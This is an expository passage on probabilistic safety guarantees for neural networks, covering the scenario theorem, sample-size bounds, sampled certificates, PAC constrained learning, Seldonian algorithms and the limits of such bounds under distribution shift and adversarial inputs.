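The same sample can be used to test several networks if they were all fixed before it was drawn. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that any bad one passes is at most 1,000 times $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and 2,062 draws keep this below one in a million. In principle, the same argument covers training. Only finitely many networks can be stored in 32-bit numbers, so with a large enough training sample there would be hardly any chance that a bad one satisfied the rule on every input. For the toy car's network, which has 234,000 parameters, that sample would need more than 500 million inputs.

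### The scenario theorem

A much smaller sample is enough when training can change only a few parameters. Suppose it can change only the access controller's final constant b. A solver draws n weakly authenticated requests and raises b as far as it can while the controller still rejects all of them, so that the system admits as many other users as possible. Without b, a request's score is 2h₁ − h₂, so the solver sets b to minus the highest such score in the sample. The controller then wrongly admits the weakly authenticated requests that score higher than every request in the sample.

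V is at most 1 per cent if the sample contains at least one of the highest-scoring 1 per cent of weakly authenticated requests. All n draws miss this group with probability $0.99^n$, so 1,375 draws are again enough. This holds even though the solver trained on them, because only one request determined b and the others served as a test.

Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, extended this kind of reasoning to convex problems with many unknowns. The method is called the scenario approach, a scenario being one sampled constraint. In a convex problem with d unknowns, at most d of the sampled constraints can change the solution when someone removes them. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, call these support constraints, and they prove that

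$$\Pr(V>\varepsilon)\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}$$

This is the same formula as for a test on fresh samples that allows d − 1 violations. A training problem with ten unknowns therefore needs 3,260 samples, the same number as a test that allows nine violations. The bound holds with equality for some problems, so no tighter bound can hold for all convex problems.

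One example fits the strip of smallest vertical width that contains all of 1,650 random points in the plane. The strip has three unknowns (its slope, height and half-width). With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, it contains at least 99 per cent of the points' underlying distribution, whatever that distribution is. An earlier bound on the probability of failure was 48.4, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

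Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler condition that is sufficient but asks for more samples than necessary:

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+d\Big)$$

They use it to design a compensator that cancels noise in a system with uncertain parameters. With three unknowns, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, it requires 5,206 samples. Because δ appears only inside a logarithm, they recommend making it practically zero.

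### A last layer trained on samples

If the hidden layers are frozen, a linear rule on the output gives one linear row in the last layer's weights for each sampled input, as it did when a MILP solver set the access controller's last layer. The theorem then limits the violation probability of the trained network. For ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, the sample sizes are roughly:

| Last layer | Unknowns | Samples, simple formula | Samples, binomial sum |
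|---|---|---|---|
| 64 features, one output | 65 | 15,800 | 11,100 |
| 128 features, ten outputs | 1,290 | 260,800 | 147,000 |

Ashok and colleagues didn't make this calculation for GDSolver. Kong and colleagues applied the theorem to a last layer with frozen features, but for certificates, not classifiers or regression networks. Applying it to GDSolver requires a derivation that depends on several conditions.

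The samples must be independent draws from the stated distribution. GDSolver's selection of misclassified images isn't random, so it doesn't meet this requirement. Counterexamples from an earlier search can stay in the problem as extra rows if they were fixed before the random draw.

The features must also be fixed before the inputs are sampled. If gradient descent has already used the same inputs to train the hidden layers, the features depend on the sample and the count of unknowns is too low. A method that alternates gradient descent with a solver therefore needs new inputs for its last solver call and must not take any gradient steps afterwards.

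Finally, the problem must be convex in the weights and have a single, well-defined solution. GDSolver's regression form has no objective that selects one. Campi and Garatti break ties by choosing the solution with the smallest norm, and for GDSolver the natural choice would be the solution that changes the old weights least.

GDSolver's classification form breaks the convexity condition because it contains yes-or-no variables. A guarantee is still possible with a larger sample if those variables belong only to labelled images chosen beforehand. GDSolver's image experiments had 320 such variables, with at most 2³²⁰ possible settings, and the remaining problem is convex for each setting. Dividing δ by 2³²⁰ raises the sample size that the simple formula requires for 1,290 unknowns from about 260,800 to 305,000, again provided that the solver has a fixed way of breaking ties. Yes-or-no variables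 attached to the sampled rule inputs would be a bigger problem because their number would grow with the sample.

*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) also studies scenario problems that are not convex. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) replaces the count of unknowns with a safety margin. Its bound holds for every solution that satisfies the sampled constraints with that margin, so it doesn't matter which one the solver returns. In the paper's example, with ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, this bound requires fewer samples than the simple formula once there are at least 573 unknowns. But the number of samples it requires grows with the square of 1/ε. At ε = 0.01 the threshold would rise to roughly 1,700 unknowns, and the layer with 1,290 would no longer benefit.

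For many rules, a fresh test is simpler. Checking a rule doesn't require labels, so if a program can generate inputs, producing another 1,375 takes almost no effort. The scenario theorem is more useful when inputs are hard to obtain, such as recorded storms or patients' histories, and nobody wants to set some aside for testing. It can also be used to calculate in advance how many rows are enough. It doesn't guarantee a test without violations, though. With 65 unknowns and 15,800 samples, V can average 0.4 per cent, and a network with that V would almost certainly break the rule somewhere in 1,375 fresh draws.

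### Certificates in ten dimensions

Kong and colleagues turned to sampling because their bound-based certificates became too slow beyond five dimensions. They train the certificate network V(x) by any method, freeze all but its last layer, then draw random states and write down the certificate's conditions at each one. These conditions are linear in the last layer's weights, and so is β, the value that V must reach in the unsafe area. A linear program can therefore find the weights that maximize β and, with it, the calculated probability of success.

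The experiments used δ = 10⁻⁹ and averaged over five runs. The table compares the running times with those of bound training, whose guarantee has no exceptions.

| System | Time, bound training | Time, 100,000 samples | ε | Time, 1 million samples | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 423 s | 2.7 s | 0.00056 | 30 s | 0.000056 |
| Random growth, 3 dimensions | 11 min | 9.4 s | 0.0013 | 93 s | 0.00013 |
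| Random growth, 5 dimensions | 32 h | 2.8 s | 0.00056 | 31 s | 0.000056 |
| Random growth, 10 dimensions | – | 9.5 s | 0.0013 | 94 s | 0.00013 |

The time depends mainly on the number of samples and unknowns. The five-dimensional system took less time than the three-dimensional one because its last layer had 16 features instead of 64. The values of ε match the binomial sum for 18 and 66 unknowns (the features, a bias and β) and are smaller than the simple formula gives.

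Kong and colleagues had to solve for the last layer as well as β. When they kept the pre-trained weights and solved only for β, at least one sampled state violated a condition in every case study.

For the ten-dimensional system, the calculated probability of success was 99.9994 per cent with a million samples. That figure assumes that the conditions also hold in the small set of states that the theorem leaves out, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they might not. This set may matter more than its size suggests. The system's states fill a cube from −100 to 100 in each dimension, and the goal is the cube from −25 to 25. The shell between the goal and the cube from −40 to 40 makes up only about 0.01 per cent of the volume. Its probability under the sampling distribution is about 0.00007, which is less than the 0.00013 permitted for the set left out. The certificate could therefore fail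 throughout this shell without contradicting the theorem, even though every successful trajectory has to cross it.

Samples of individual states do not directly answer a question about whole trajectories. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for training control policies, defines its guarantee over whole scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of random disturbances. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of scenarios lead to a safety violation or to a total reward below a stated minimum. The minimum reward matters too, since a policy that is safe only because it does nothing could be guaranteed only a low one.

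### Learning under constraints without a solver

Gradient descent can also have a probabilistic guarantee. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) extended the standard theory of learning from samples to problems with constraints. It distinguishes requirements that must hold on average from those that must hold at individual inputs. With probability 1 − δ, a successful learner must come within ε of the lowest possible loss, exceed each average limit by at most ε, and meet each pointwise requirement except on a set of inputs with probability at most ε. Each requirement can have its own distribution, so developers can sample the condition region separately from the ordinary training data. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) still uses essentially this definition of successful learning.

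Their main theorem is encouraging. If a class of models can learn without constraints, it can also learn with them, by minimising the loss on the sample subject to the sampled constraints. The required number of samples is a constant times

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where d is now the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. If d is 65, ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, this comes to about 788,000 before multiplying by the constant, which the theorem leaves unspecified. The scenario theorem needs far fewer samples, but it requires convexity.

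The theorem assumes that the constrained problem can be solved, but for a neural network that problem is non-convex. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore work with its dual instead. Each constraint gets a weight λ, as in penalty training, but the algorithm adjusts λ during training. It trains the network for the current λ, then raises λ if the constraint fails and lowers it, but never below zero, if the constraint holds with room to spare.

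In the earlier example, only b could change, the ordinary loss was (b + 0.3)², and the rule required b ≤ −0.6. For a given λ, the best b is −0.3 − λ/2. If λ starts at 0 and increases by the remaining violation, 0.6 + b, after each round, its successive values are 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, approaching 0.6, the value needed to satisfy the rule. Nobody has to know that value in advance. The violation halves each round but never reaches zero, so the target needs a small margin, as in the counterexample loop.

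The method needs no logic or integer solver, because each step is an ordinary unconstrained training problem. Chamon and Ribeiro prove that, under conditions they call mild, solving the dual problem meets the requirements to within ε. The loss may exceed the best possible by an amount that depends on how expressive the network is and how strict the requirements are. But training a deep network is still a non-convex problem, and gradient descent may not solve even the unconstrained version. A fresh test of the finished network avoids this uncertainty.

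### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, made such a test part of the learning algorithm. Their paper appeared in *Science* in 2019, and they call the algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, and the algorithm a, given random data D, has to satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

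To bound the violation probability by 1 per cent, for example, one can set g to V − 0.01.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to select a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test. It then tests the candidate on the other part and returns it only if the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". The guarantee depends on allowing this answer, because no algorithm can always find a safe and useful network from the data it is given. However, an algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would also satisfy the requirement.

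A Seldonian algorithm doesn't need a MILP or SMT solver, and any training method can produce the candidate. However, the choice of statistical test greatly affects how many inputs are needed. Thomas and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any measure with a limited range. If a test on 1,375 inputs finds no violations, Hoeffding's inequality shows only that V is at most 7.1 per cent, with the same one-in-a-million δ. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take about 69,000 inputs with Hoeffding's inequality, but only 1,375 with the exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes.

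They also mention Student's t-test, which often needs less data but assumes that averages follow a particular distribution. They call algorithms that rely on such reasonable but false assumptions "quasi-Seldonian".

One experiment used entrance exams to predict the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil. Three standard methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The new algorithms kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with approximately 95 per cent confidence.

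In another experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed treatment that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. In 200 trials the Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data. These results concern averages over people or days, so they don't guarantee fair or safe treatment for each person. A method that tunes a controller while keeping it out of unsafe states with high probability also counts as quasi-Seldonian, according to an earlier and longer paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017).

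*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares these guarantees with others that hold only on average over possible samples. In the example where the solver sets b, V averages 1/(n + 1), so 99 requests are enough for an average of 1 per cent. But a particular sample of 99 has a 37 per cent chance of producing a V above 1 per cent. According to the paper, high-probability guarantees are more conservative but protect better against the worst outcomes. It also notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate one trained by someone else. A safety test could still accept or reject such a network, but couldn't improve it.

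### Adding up proven boxes

V can also be bounded without sampling, in which case the bound has no δ. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues divide the input space into boxes, prove the rule in as many as they can, and add up the probabilities of those boxes. The total is a lower bound on the chance that the rule holds.

Dividing the access controller's condition region into ten slices along a and four along s gives 40 cells. Interval propagation proves the rule in 32 of them, so V is certainly at most 20 per cent. The true value of V is 7.5 per cent, and smaller cells would bring the bound closer to it.

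Their own robustness rule says that if two random inputs are close together, the outputs should, with high probability, differ by at most k times as much as the inputs. They describe the distribution with a generator, such as that of a GAN, and divide the space of the generator's random inputs into boxes, rather than the space of images. This makes the probability of each box easy to calculate, but the result applies only to images drawn from the generator. As the number of the generator's random inputs increases, the number of boxes also grows far faster than the sample needed for a statistical test.

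### Random faults and attackers

Even for random faults, a bound on V is useful only if the distribution describes them well and ε is small enough for the number of decisions. A system that handles 1,000 covered requests a day with V = 1 per cent makes about ten mistakes a day. To show that V is at most one in a billion, with δ = one in a million, a test would need nearly 14 billion draws without a violation. In practice a simulator would generate those draws, and an error in it could easily matter more than ε.

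A common mistake is to treat consecutive readings as independent, which makes the stated confidence too high. A thousand frames of one video are not a thousand independent driving situations, and 1,375 requests from a few users may all be alike.

A change in the distribution can invalidate the bound. Suppose b is −0.49 and the controller breaks the rule for 1 per cent of uniformly distributed weakly authenticated requests. If all users start to ask for at least 0.9 of full access, the figure rises to 9.9 per cent. If no kind of input has become more than ten times as likely, V can't exceed ten times the old bound. Without a known limit on the change, the old test gives no bound.

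The extreme case is an attacker, who chooses the distribution. When a solver sets b from 1,375 random requests, b is typically about −0.57 and V is below 0.1 per cent. The request (1, 0.2) still scores +0.03, so an attacker who sends it always gets in. More samples shrink the violating corner, but with this objective the solver practically never eliminates it.

Deliberate searches also find failures that are not apparent from average performance. Marzari's doctoral thesis from February 2026, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, describes a robot that generally reaches its target using only distance readings from a laser scanner. Formal verification found an input for which the robot moved back and forth endlessly. Adding an obstacle changed the readings, and the robot escaped. This fault may be tolerable if the robot rarely encounters such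 readings, but someone who wanted to stop it could arrange the room to produce them.

Sampling can still help against an attacker who can't choose the original input but can change each of its values by up to 0.05. Suppose we draw 1,375 inputs and test a stronger rule on each, using a verifier to check that the original rule holds for every change the attacker could make. If all of them pass, then with the same confidence as before, at most 1 per cent of inputs have a counterexample within the attacker's reach. This guarantee doesn't protect against an attacker who can also choose the original input, as anyone who fills in the access request can.
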